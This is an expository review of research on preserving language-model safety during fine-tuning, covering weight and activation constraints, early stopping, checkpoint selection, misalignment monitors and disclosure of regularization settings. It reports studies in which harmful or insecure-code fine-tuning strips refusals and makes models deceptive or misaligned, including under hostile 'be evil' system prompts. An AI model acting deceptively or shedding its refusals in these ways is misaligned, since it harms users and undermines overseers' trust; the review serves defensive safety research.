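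AsFT was tested by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 news-topic classification examples, 10% of which were replaced with harmful ones. Plain SFT produced 17.6% harmful outputs and AsFT produced 4.0%, both with 84.3% accuracy. On GSM8K, AsFT reduced the harmful share from 56.0% to 14.4% and slightly raised accuracy. Any μ between 0.1 and 10 worked, while higher values reduced accuracy. When the news data contained no harmful examples, the harmful share was only 2.4% with plain SFT and 1.6% with AsFT.

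The alignment direction probably does not explain the benefit. It is one direction in a space with millions of dimensions, and harmful updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with it, so less than a millionth of their squared length lay along it. The penalty therefore applies to nearly the whole update and is close to an L2 penalty towards the starting weights.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this reading. When they penalized only movement along the alignment direction, harmful outputs stayed common, as expected if the weights hardly moved in that direction anyway. Their six baselines do not include the obvious comparison, an L2 penalty of the same strength. The L2 penalty failed in Kim's tests, but those used full fine-tuning, harmless data and a penalty of unknown strength, so AsFT could still turn out to be a well-tuned general limit on weight movement.

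### Limiting weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a limit on weights alone leaves a gap. A layer multiplies its input h by its weights W, so to a first approximation the change in its output depends on

W × (change in h) + (change in W) × h

Even if the weights W stay the same, the output can change because the activations h change. If a penalty holds h steady on a few known prompts, changes in W can still alter the response to a new prompt. The CWAC method limits changes in both W and h.

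For the weights, they run harmful prompts that the original model refuses and record the inputs to certain layers. They then find the directions in which these inputs hardly vary and project each weight update onto those directions, so the updated layer gives nearly the same output on those prompts. For the activations, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into separate features. During fine-tuning, they penalize changes in the features tied to refusal, measured on harmful prompts.

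The paper reports the lowest harmful scores among the methods compared, on four models and several tasks, with little loss of accuracy. The theory is less convincing than the method. For a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if an earlier layer's weights have changed, so a strict limit on every layer's weights would also hold the activations steady. The practical reason to limit activations as well is that weight limits are loose and cover only some layers, and small changes can add up through the network.

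### The objection from curvature

Springer and colleagues argue that blocking dangerous directions at the outset gives false reassurance. Their argument has four steps:

1. Refusals are sensitive to a small number of directions among billions. Movement in the others hardly affects them.
2. The first updates from a harmless task almost entirely miss the sensitive directions, as random updates would.
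3. The slope of the task's loss changes as the weights move, so later updates point elsewhere. This curvature can turn them towards the sensitive directions.
4. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, which gives the fourth power.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and s, which both start at zero. Raising x helps with mathematics, refusals depend on s staying at zero, and the task loss is −x − xs. At first, changing s doesn't affect the task loss, so only x moves. Once x is positive, raising s also lowers the task loss, so s starts to rise. Early in training, x is about t and s is about t²/2, where t is training time. If the decline in safety is s²/2, it grows as t⁴/8.

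Time here means the sum of the learning rate over all the steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would therefore produce the same weights, and a smaller learning rate would protect refusals only if the model also learned less. The tuned settings in Kim's tests gave a lower ASR and a higher MT-Bench score on Dolly, which seems to conflict with that prediction. But the theory describes smooth gradient descent, and real training uses AdamW on noisy batches.

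The theorem also describes training without any limit. In the example, a developer who resets s to zero after every step can train x for as long as necessary with no loss of safety. The proof therefore doesn't cover methods that act at every step, such as CWAC, as long as the sensitive directions stay fixed. Springer and colleagues reply that these directions rotate during training, so a projection needs continual updating, but CWAC computes its projection only once. In practice, AdamW also rescales each weight's update separately, which can push the overall update back into a blocked direction unless the projection comes after the rescaling.

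This objection applies less to a plain limit on distance. If the weights have moved only a little in total, they can't have moved far in any direction, even if their path curves. But the limit may also prevent the model from learning its task.

There is little evidence for the third step. Springer and colleagues assume that the curvature has the required effect, because measuring it in a large model takes too much computation. They measured instead how far finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap separated most damaging datasets from harmless ones, but it did not identify a damaging set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, it gave no clear separation. These results are better evidence that a few directions matter than that the path bends towards them.

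Curvature may also help restore safety after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, including after fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Is there a separate safety direction?

Targeted limits also depend on safety having its own directions in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They ranked directions by how much alignment training had changed the weights along them, then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture. Movement along the top directions had an unusually large effect on both mathematics and harmful behaviour. If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have depended on them more than the mathematics updates did.

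Filtering out the harmful part of a mixed update didn't work either. Training Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture with 20% harmful data raised its GSM8K score from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Discarding half the directions according to the alignment ranking gave 65% and 1.69. Discarding a random half gave 64% and 1.57, so the ranking offered no advantage. Updates from harmful data also overlapped more with updates from mathematics data than with those from alignment training.

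This finding and the claim that a few directions govern safety could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Springer and colleagues identified their sensitive directions from safe answers alone and didn't test whether other abilities also depend on them. If refusals and mathematics depend on the same few directions, protecting those directions will reduce mathematical performance, as Safe LoRA did on Llama. The loss may not be universal, since Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

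The finding also does not prove that nothing can be protected. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for linear directions in overall weight changes and in the activity that different prompts produce. CWAC derives its directions from the inputs that particular layers receive from harmful prompts, which is a different test. Coalson and Hong switched refusals off by removing certain directions of activity, which suggests that a direction can be necessary for refusals even if harmful and harmless prompts share much of their activity.

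*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that large models contain so much redundancy that harmful fine-tuning can get around any internal limit. Its method therefore constrains the last step of the process, which makes it more like a KL penalty on harmful requests than a limit on the weights.

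## Deciding when to stop training

Training for fewer steps is the simplest way to limit how far the weights move, and it saves computation. Stopping early helps protect refusals if the model learns its task before its safety behaviour degrades, but does little if the safety behaviour degrades first.

### What stopping early holds back

If the task loss along one direction in the weights is quadratic with curvature k, plain gradient descent covers a share of 1 − e^(−kt) of the distance to the minimum, where t is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. An L2 penalty of strength c towards the starting weights would limit the model to k/(k + c) of that distance, however long training ran. The two shares are similar when c is 1/t.

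At t = 10, training has covered 99.995% of the distance to the task optimum in a direction with a curvature of 1, but only 9.5% in one with a curvature of 0.01. An L2 penalty with c = 0.1 gives 91% and 9.1%. Early stopping therefore hardly restrains what the model learns quickly. It protects refusals only if the changes that weaken them lie in directions where the task loss has low curvature. AdamW rescales each weight's update, so early stopping resembles an L2 penalty less closely in real runs.

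### Why the usual rule misses safety

To avoid overfitting, developers usually set aside some of the task data, measure the loss on it at intervals, and stop training once that loss no longer falls. But if the task is mathematics, none of the set-aside examples will be a request for a scam message, and the model could stop refusing harmful requests without any change in the loss. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) say in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that standard training signals such as loss largely fail to detect emergent misalignment.

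When the data are harmful, the rule can select a worse model, because the set-aside examples contain the same bad advice and a lower loss means that the model has learned more of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times. Runs with a lower loss on that data had lower alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.84 on a set of 320 questions. A developer who kept the run with the lowest loss would tend to keep one of the most misaligned.

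### Ordinary data can do its damage early

Even one epoch may be too long with harmless data. Guo and colleagues found that 100 Alpaca examples were enough to break most of Llama's refusals. When they used the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the attack success rate (ASR) still exceeded 52%. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training small models for three epochs instead of one seldom made much difference to how often they complied with harmful requests in English. Some of those models were already damaged after the first epoch, so stopping there would not have kept them safe.

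Other runs leave more time to stop. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its safety score held up for a while before it collapsed, so stopping at the right time would have preserved most of it. The theory proposed by Springer and colleagues also supports early stopping. If damage grows with the fourth power of training time, a run stopped at 80% of its planned length suffers only 41% of the damage of the full run, though the law applies only early in training.

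*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that early stopping cannot avoid forgetting. It found a strong linear relationship between how well a model learned a new task with LoRA and how much the model forgot. Because the relationship is linear, each equal gain in learning brings the same amount of forgetting, so no stopping point offers a better trade-off than another.

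Training for longer is riskier when the data contains harmful examples. When Wang and colleagues, who developed PACT, mixed such examples into GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's safety and its confidence in the words that start a refusal both fell as the epochs passed.

### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

The best evidence for early stopping concerns emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families on 5,400 examples of insecure code. The models had between 4 and 671 billion weights. Each run used LoRA for one epoch of about 40 steps, and nearly every model had two seeds. They report saving a checkpoint every five steps, but the safe steps in their main table are all multiples of four.

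They measured task skill and alignment at each checkpoint. The task score was the checkpoint's skill at writing insecure code as a share of the final model's. To measure alignment, they had the model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They then compared each model with a twin trained on secure code, to cancel out any harm common to all code training. They counted a checkpoint as safe if the twins' scores did not differ significantly (p of at least 0.05).

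By this measure, 7 of the 23 runs ended misaligned. For each of these, the table shows the last safe checkpoint and the share of the task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 97% learned | Step 12, 75% learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8, 93% learned | Step 8, 100% learned |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unaffected | Step 28, 87% learned |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Unaffected | Step 32, 100% learned |
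| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Unaffected | Step 36, 99% learned |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by then, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. But the right time to stop varied. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed and only until step 12 with the other, so a developer can't reuse a stopping step from an earlier run.

Results were much less encouraging for the models trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 of which became misaligned. Eleven had their last safe checkpoint within the first four steps, and the other had none. By that point the loss had completed an average of 38.6% of its eventual fall, and no model had reached 90%. The 38.6% measures progress by loss, not skill, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 93%, but four steps out of 40 is still early in training. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the results differ because medical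 advice is closer in meaning than code to the test's questions about harm.

### What "safe" leaves out

The significance test was lenient. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 finished 1.34 points below its twin on the ten-point scale, yet counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.205. The same test was also used to judge which checkpoints were safe. Searching backwards until a checkpoint passes makes it more likely that a misaligned one will be accepted by chance. If eight checkpoints were all misaligned and the test detected each with 80% probability, at least one would pass 83% of the time, assuming independent errors.

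The comparison with a twin also leaves out any damage that harmless fine-tuning does by itself, which is the damage most customers have to worry about. The sentence openings don't test refusals either. Schreiber and Goldstein separately trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it became much more deceptive but still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 99.0% before. A stopping point that avoids emergent misalignment may therefore be the wrong one for refusals.

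Stopping early can also hide misalignment that reappears under hostile system prompts. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the 21–27% of its twin trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When a prompt told it to be evil, the early-stopped version gave 45% misaligned answers, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the twin.

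The onset may appear late partly because the change is at first too small to detect. Nadaf (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the first update on insecure code pushed a 14B Qwen model towards misaligned answers. The strength of that push on each group of prompts correlated at nearly 0.8 with how far the model had moved by step 375. But a first update on ordinary chat pushed the same way, so this early drift is not a reliable sign of bad data.

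### Twenty-nine schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict the case for early stopping. They asked whether a different route through training could reach an equally low loss with less misalignment. According to the abstract, they trained the same model on the same risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate.

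They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a higher alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in score. On the 24 questions commonly used in this research, the gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or more questions, it was only 1.5 to 4.1 points. They concluded that no schedule had found a meaningfully better solution.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared points along a single run, while Zhang and colleagues compared finished runs at similar or lower loss. When alignment is plotted against task loss, all the schedules fall on roughly the same curve. For insecure code, that curve seems to stay fairly level until the model has learned most of the task, and then drop. A developer who stops before the drop accepts a slightly higher loss, and the comparison of schedules doesn't count that as an improvement.

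The remaining disagreement is about when in training alignment drops, and differences in the training data probably explain it. Financial advice resembles medical advice more than code, and Zhang and colleagues usually saw misalignment rise gradually as the loss fell, rather than suddenly late in training. Their finished runs had average alignment scores of only 18 to 38 out of 100, so none shows how much alignment stopping at the right time would have preserved. When a model is trained on bad advice, early stopping probably preserves alignment mainly because the model learns less of the task.

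### When a constraint wears out

A constraint that works for one epoch may fail over several. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this in *BLOCK-EM* with their penalty on about 20 internal features, all in a single layer, that control misaligned behaviour.

After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with plain SFT. A very strong regularization penalty cut that to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent. Misalignment gradually came back over further epochs, even when the penalty was strong.

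Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the return of misalignment to the layer they had constrained, or earlier layers. Misalignment still returned when they froze all the later layers, but restoring the original model's activations at the constrained layer removed it. Fine-tuning had apparently produced the misalignment through other features. When they added newly identified features to the penalty, misalignment stayed lower.

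A developer therefore has to test a constraint at the length of training it will be used for. This is harder for a company that sells fine-tuning, because its customers choose the number of epochs. *TRACE* (2026) tested defences at 5 to 30 epochs. On one harmful dataset, longer training lowered a Qwen model's safety rate from 36% to 23% with one existing defence and raised it from 44% to 83% with another. The second defence acts only when the model has moved far from its safe state, so a short run can fail to trigger it.

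### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who controls the run can choose a checkpoint like this:

1. Before training, split the safety prompts into a selection set and a final set, keeping rewordings of the same request together. Split the held-out task examples too.
2. Write down the highest acceptable ASR, the highest acceptable rate of refusing harmless requests, and the lowest acceptable task score.
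3. Save checkpoints close together at first, for instance after 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and then at regular intervals.
4. Test each one on the selection set as training proceeds.
5. Stop when a checkpoint fails a safety limit and a repeat test confirms it. Keep the earlier checkpoint with the best task score.
6. Test that checkpoint once on the final set, and report the result whatever it is.

The limit should allow for sampling error. To be reasonably sure that the true ASR is below 5%, a developer testing 520 prompts should accept no more than 17 harmful answers (3.3%). This is stricter than checking whether the model differs significantly from the original, because a bad checkpoint can pass that check when there are too few prompts to detect the difference.

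The final set matters because the checkpoint with the best result on the selection set tends to look safer than it is. If ten checkpoints all had a true ASR of 10% and the developer tested each on 100 prompts, the lowest measured ASR would typically be between 5% and 6%. The 16-point gap between schedules, which nearly vanished with more questions, is a real example. If the chosen checkpoint fails on the final set, the developer needs new prompts to test the next one, because reusing the same prompts would make them a second selection set.

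One kind of safety test is not enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that particular behaviours can shift greatly even when the overall misalignment rate is low. In the study of insecure code, only 5 of the 15 affected runs showed both emergent misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a developer who tested for only one of these would have missed some of the affected runs.

Frequent testing takes a lot of compute, so a signal that takes less could show when a full test is due. Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven patterns of internal activity, including ones for harmlessness and power-seeking, every ten steps in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They fitted a monitor based on these patterns on four datasets and tested it on three others, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and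 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning by the time the model crossed the threshold. In the other four, the warning came late or not at all. The monitor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

Simpler signals, such as gradient sizes and changes in LoRA weights, look less dependable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that neither reliably coincided with the onset of misalignment.

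If a developer stops training too late, the harm to the model's safety behaviour may be reversible. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that further training restored aligned behaviour from every checkpoint of one misaligned run. However, a quick repair may not be real. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the effect. If the developer still has an earlier checkpoint that passed, going back to it is simpler than training further.

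### When to stop safety training

Safety fine-tuning poses the opposite problem, because the developer wants the model to change. Stopping too soon could produce a model that refuses harmful requests in current tests but not after later fine-tuning. Attack success rate (ASR) can't reveal this once it is near zero, because it can't fall much further.

The closest evidence comes from *LoX*, where models trained on more safety data kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on GSM8K. That experiment varied the number of examples, not the stopping point. More examples usually mean both more steps and more variety, so the result doesn't show that training longer on the same data would help.

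There is even less evidence on stopping too late. Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost their safe behaviour faster when trained on unsafe data, but they did not look for a best stopping point. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). However, starting alignment did not predict how much more harm insecure code did than secure code, so the correlation may only reflect how sensitive those models are to any fine-tuning. They also compared different models, rather than the same model after shorter and longer safety training.

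A developer can check whether more safety training helps by saving several checkpoints during the training, briefly fine-tuning a copy of each on the same ordinary data, and then comparing their attack success rates (ASR). If the later checkpoints resist attacks no better than the earlier ones but refuse more harmless requests, safety training has gone on too long.

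## Which regularization settings developers disclose

Anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model inherits that developer's choices of λ, β, dropout and stopping point, but can account for them only if they are public. Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo and Tülu models, publishes most of its settings along with its data and code. Other developers publish less, and readers can misinterpret even OLMo's numbers if they don't check how the code used them.

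### OLMo 2, stage by stage

Two outside studies give an unusually full account of the training settings for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) lists Ai2's pretraining configuration. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a rerun of the later stages from Ai2's published files and lists the settings for each. Those stages were mid-training (a shorter run on selected text), SFT, DPO (preference training on pairs of better and worse answers), and two rounds of RL.

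The last column below gives the fraction of its initial value that a weight would keep if only weight decay acted on it. This fraction is e^(−λS), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and S is the sum of the learning rates over the training steps.

| Stage | λ | β | Peak learning rate | Updates | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1 | – | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,907,359 | Almost 0% |
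| Mid-training | 0.1 | – | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,852 | 91.5% |
| SFT | 0 | – | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13,466 | 100% |
| DPO | 0 | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,905 | 100% |
| RL, each round | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,208 | 99.997% |

With weight decay of λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient updates would shrink to almost zero during pretraining, where the learning rates summed over all steps (S) come to about 500. In the much shorter OLMo-2 runs by Han and colleagues, the same λ left such a weight at 73% of its original size. Developers who publish λ therefore also need to publish the learning rate and the number of steps.

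It also matters which weights the decay applies to. Ai2's configuration exempts the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, but includes the normalization gains, which scale the activity inside each layer. Over a run this long, training has to keep counteracting the decay that pulls the non-exempt weights toward zero.

The weight decay λ of 0.01 in RL has practically no effect. It is the default in PyTorch's AdamW, so the developers may have left it unchanged.

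In RL, Ai2 multiplies the score for a correct answer by ten, which would normally make the penalty at a given β ten times weaker relative to the reward. The scaling probably makes no difference here, because the training normalizes rewards within each group of answers. Standard GRPO does this by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. Each round penalizes drift from the model it started with, so if the first round weakened some refusals, the penalty in the second would help preserve the weakened version.

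None of these stages is dedicated to safety. Any safety examples in the SFT data were trained with the same learning rate and λ as the rest of the data.

### Where the files and the runs disagree

The rerun turned up several places where a careful reader of the published settings would still have got something wrong.

The z-loss is a small penalty that stops a model's raw output scores from growing too large. Ai2's mid-training configuration file sets its strength to 10⁻⁵, but the training code never passes that value on, so it used the default of 10⁻⁴, ten times the published strength. This is unlikely to affect refusals, but the same mistake with β would affect them.

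The learning rate in RL is uncertain too. Ai2's commands set it to 5 × 10⁻⁷, but its experiment names include 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷. The logged configurations, which would show the rate used, are not public. If it was 9 × 10⁻⁷, the weights could have moved almost twice as far as they would have at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

In SFT, Ai2's logged run summed the loss over tokens, whereas the rerun averaged it within each small batch. AdamW cancels most of the difference in scale, but the two versions still weight long and short answers differently. If the loss had included a KL penalty, the mismatch could also have changed the penalty's effective weight, β, by a large factor.

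The stopping point is easier to determine. The released OLMo 2 1B Instruct corresponds to step 2,000 of the second RL round. The rerun continued that round to step 2,604, so someone who repeated the whole round would end up with a slightly different model.

### One β, very different runs

Ai2's next report, *Olmo 3* (2025), again gives a β of 5 for DPO. This doesn't make its penalty fifty times as strong as in the many projects that use 0.1, because the two values apply to different formulas. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), which trains variants of OLMo 2, uses β = 0.1 with the plain DPO loss and β = 5 with a length-normalized one.

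Let D be ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)], which measures how much more probable an answer y has become than it was under the reference model. Let n be the answer's length in tokens. With c for the better answer and r for the worse one, and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the losses are

plain: −ln σ(β[D_c − D_r])

length-normalized: −ln σ(β[D_c/n_c − D_r/n_r])

If both answers have n tokens, a β of 5 in the second formula is equivalent to a β of 5/n in the first. At 50 tokens this is 0.1, so the two conventions agree. For a 300-token answer it is 0.017, about one-sixth as strong as 0.1, and for a 10,000-token reasoning trace it is 0.0005.

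The learning rate makes the comparison even harder. Under AdamW, a weight can move by roughly S at most, even if every step goes in the same direction. The next table gives this limit for four DPO runs, with the number of Olmo 3 steps estimated from the number of answer pairs and the batch size.

| DPO run | β | Peak learning rate | Steps | Most a weight can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,905 | 0.0036 |
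| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,030 | 0.0010 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,170 | 0.00005 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,560 | 0.00005 |

All four runs use the same β, but the limit for the 7B Instruct model is about 22 times that for the 7B Think model. A survey that recorded only β would not show this difference.

Anyone copying a training setup needs the batch size as well as the learning rate. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect a model's training data, retrained Olmo 3 7B with the published β, learning rate and number of epochs. However, it reports a DPO batch size of 32, where Ai2 used 128. On the same data, the smaller batch means four times as many steps, so the weights could move up to four times as far.

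### What Olmo 3 discloses about RL and stopping

Ai2 dropped the KL penalty from RL in Olmo 3 because, according to the report, omitting it is common practice, allows less restricted updates, and did not cause over-optimization or unstable training. These reasons do not address how omitting the penalty affects refusals.

The training still limited change through clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 27.2% above its value when the model generated the batch, or to lower it more than 20% below that value. Clipping slows change but doesn't limit the total across batches. For example, ten successive rises of 27.2% would multiply a probability by about 11.

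*Olmo 3* also includes a chart showing that the 7B Think model's KL divergence from its reference grew steadily during RL. This is arguably more useful to publish than β, because it shows how far the model actually moved. The chart would be more useful still if it showed harmful prompts and mathematics prompts separately.

Ai2 decided when to stop DPO training by choosing the dataset size. It trained for one epoch on different numbers of answer pairs and kept the version that did best. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, but scores on the 2024 AIME were still rising at that point. The settings table lists 260,000 pairs and one epoch, and someone who saw only those figures would not guess that the number of pairs was a form of early stopping.

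For the final Instruct model, Ai2 chose an RL checkpoint by average score, answer length and what it calls a "vibe test", in which staff read the answers. If a checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests, that could affect the choice only by changing the average score or if staff noticed it. A fixed limit on attack success rate (ASR) would be a stronger safeguard.

Ai2 has released more since then. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announces five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with training code and intermediate checkpoints. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December, presents a research agent of 4 billion weights with its code and data. The Olmicro models have had no safety training, so they are a good starting point for testing how pretraining choices affect safety training.

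### Open-weight and closed models

Outside the fully open projects, disclosure varies by company and training stage. For pretraining, Han and colleagues cite the papers on GPT-3 (2020), Llama (2023) and OLMo 2 as examples of runs with a known weight decay (λ) of 0.1. OpenAI thus published this setting for GPT-3, then its leading model, but withheld the training method from its 2023 GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety.

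Meta's Llama 3 report gives a β of 0.1 for DPO. But Bordt and colleagues had to assume a value for the weight decay, λ, when they estimated how much of its early training Llama 3 405B had forgotten. In their formula, an error of a factor of two in λ would change the estimate of how far back the model retains its training data by the same factor.

DeepSeek has disclosed more of its settings than most developers. Its reports give a weight decay (λ) of 0.1 for pretraining DeepSeek-V3 and a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the RL run that produced R1-Zero. They also say that the reference model was replaced with the current model every 400 steps, and the coefficient would be misleading without that detail. *Olmo 3* cites the report on GLM-4.5, another open-weight model, as a precedent for leaving out the KL penalty.

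### Defaults and fine-tuning services

When a paper doesn't mention a setting, its most likely value is the software's default. Much open fine-tuning uses three Hugging Face libraries: Trainer for general training, TRL for preference training and RL, and PEFT for LoRA. These were their defaults in 2025, with PyTorch's for comparison.

| Software | Setting | Default in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, AdamW | λ | 0.01 |
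| Trainer | λ | 0 |
| TRL, DPO | β | 0.1 |
| TRL, GRPO | β | 0 (previously 0.04) |
| PEFT, LoRA | Dropout | 0 |

"AdamW with default settings" can mean a λ of 0.01 or no decay at all. The difference is negligible in a short fine-tuning run, but TRL's removal of the KL penalty from its GRPO defaults could matter more. A team that relied on the old default and then updated TRL lost the penalty without editing its script. If two papers both report "GRPO with TRL defaults", one may have used a reference model and the other may not have.

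Commercial fine-tuning services disclose only some of their settings. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's service let customers set only the number of epochs. By 2025 it also let them set the batch size, a learning-rate multiplier and, for DPO, β. Customers can use the multiplier to halve the learning rate, but they can't calculate how far the weights might move because the service doesn't show the base rate. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI also adds safety measures that don't appear in the list of settings.

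### What the transparency index measures

The best-known outside check on disclosure is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published yearly by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

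The total score is a poor guide to whether a company discloses its regularization settings. The indicators range from training data to the effects of a model after release, so a company's score could change a lot without any change in which coefficients it publishes. Finding λ or β requires reading the individual company's report.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The index team wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A report can include previously unpublished facts only if the company wrote it. The models covered include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

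### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to document these settings, though it doesn't name them. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". A KL penalty is part of what a model is optimized for, and a provider could reasonably count its coefficient, β, as a relevant parameter, but could also describe the penalty without giving its value.

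For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the annex also requires a description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. This requirement is the most directly relevant to safety training, but it doesn't specify regularization coefficients either.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns these duties into a form on which companies describe the main stages of training and the key design choices in general terms. A company could fill it in properly without giving λ, β or a stopping rule.

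Under the EU AI Act, providers give their technical documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials must keep it confidential, so few people would see any regularization settings it contained. Companies that build on a model receive a separate, shorter set of information under Annex XII, mainly about how to integrate the model and what data went into it. A bank that fine-tunes a chat model is therefore not entitled to know how strongly the developer penalized departures from the starting model during safety training. Providers of openly licensed models need not produce either set of documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

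This fits a trend described in Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), in which voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The report argues that this can't replace public transparency. It covers the effects of models after release, but the argument also applies to regularization settings, because a regulator can check whether a company documented its KL penalty but is much less likely to retrain the model with a different one.

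### Is it worth publishing the values?

The main reason to publish these settings is to let others replicate the training. Open settings made it possible, for example, to rerun OLMo 2 with 7,814 documents inserted into mid-training and compare the result with Ai2's own model, which was not trained on them. Both models then went through the same SFT, DPO and RL. Afterwards, documents that the rerun model had been trained on once were still detectably more probable, with 89% of the original effect remaining.

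Safety researchers could use the same design, changing only λ or β in one stage and measuring how many refusals remain. The post-training used between 8 and 16 GPUs at a time, which is within reach of many university groups, but the experiment is impossible on a closed model.

A customer might want to add safety data before fine-tuning a model if the developer's safety training kept it close to an earlier model that often complied with harmful requests. To judge this, the customer would need the developer to disclose the regularization coefficients, which model served as the reference, and how safe that model was.

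Companies object that training recipes are trade secrets. Lambert writes that cutting-edge research in this area is often hidden within large technology companies, and mentions a large industry that sells such training as a service. The objection is partly reasonable for the data, the reward model and the number of steps, which gives the amount of data when multiplied by the batch size. It is much weaker for λ, because so many known pretraining runs use the same value.

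Disclosing the regularization settings of an open-weight model gives little extra help to an attacker who wants to strip out its safety behaviour, because anyone with the weights can do that with a small harmful dataset and a few training steps, whatever β the developer used. A hosted service has a better reason for secrecy. If it stops any customer's fine-tuning run that moves more than a certain distance from the original model, publishing the threshold would show an attacker how far a run can move without being stopped.

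The strongest objection to publishing regularization coefficients is that they mean little without the data and code. The z-loss error and the two DPO formulas both support this objection. A bare list of coefficients could even do harm, by encouraging people to copy a β of 5 into a script where it means something else. That is a good argument for publishing a little more than the coefficients, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

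### The smallest useful disclosure

A developer could meet most of these objections with one short entry for each stage after pretraining. It would give:

- the starting checkpoint, and the reference model if there is one
- λ, the weights it doesn't apply to, and S, the sum of the learning rates
- β, with the loss formula, the range of the reward and any normalization of it
- the dropout rate
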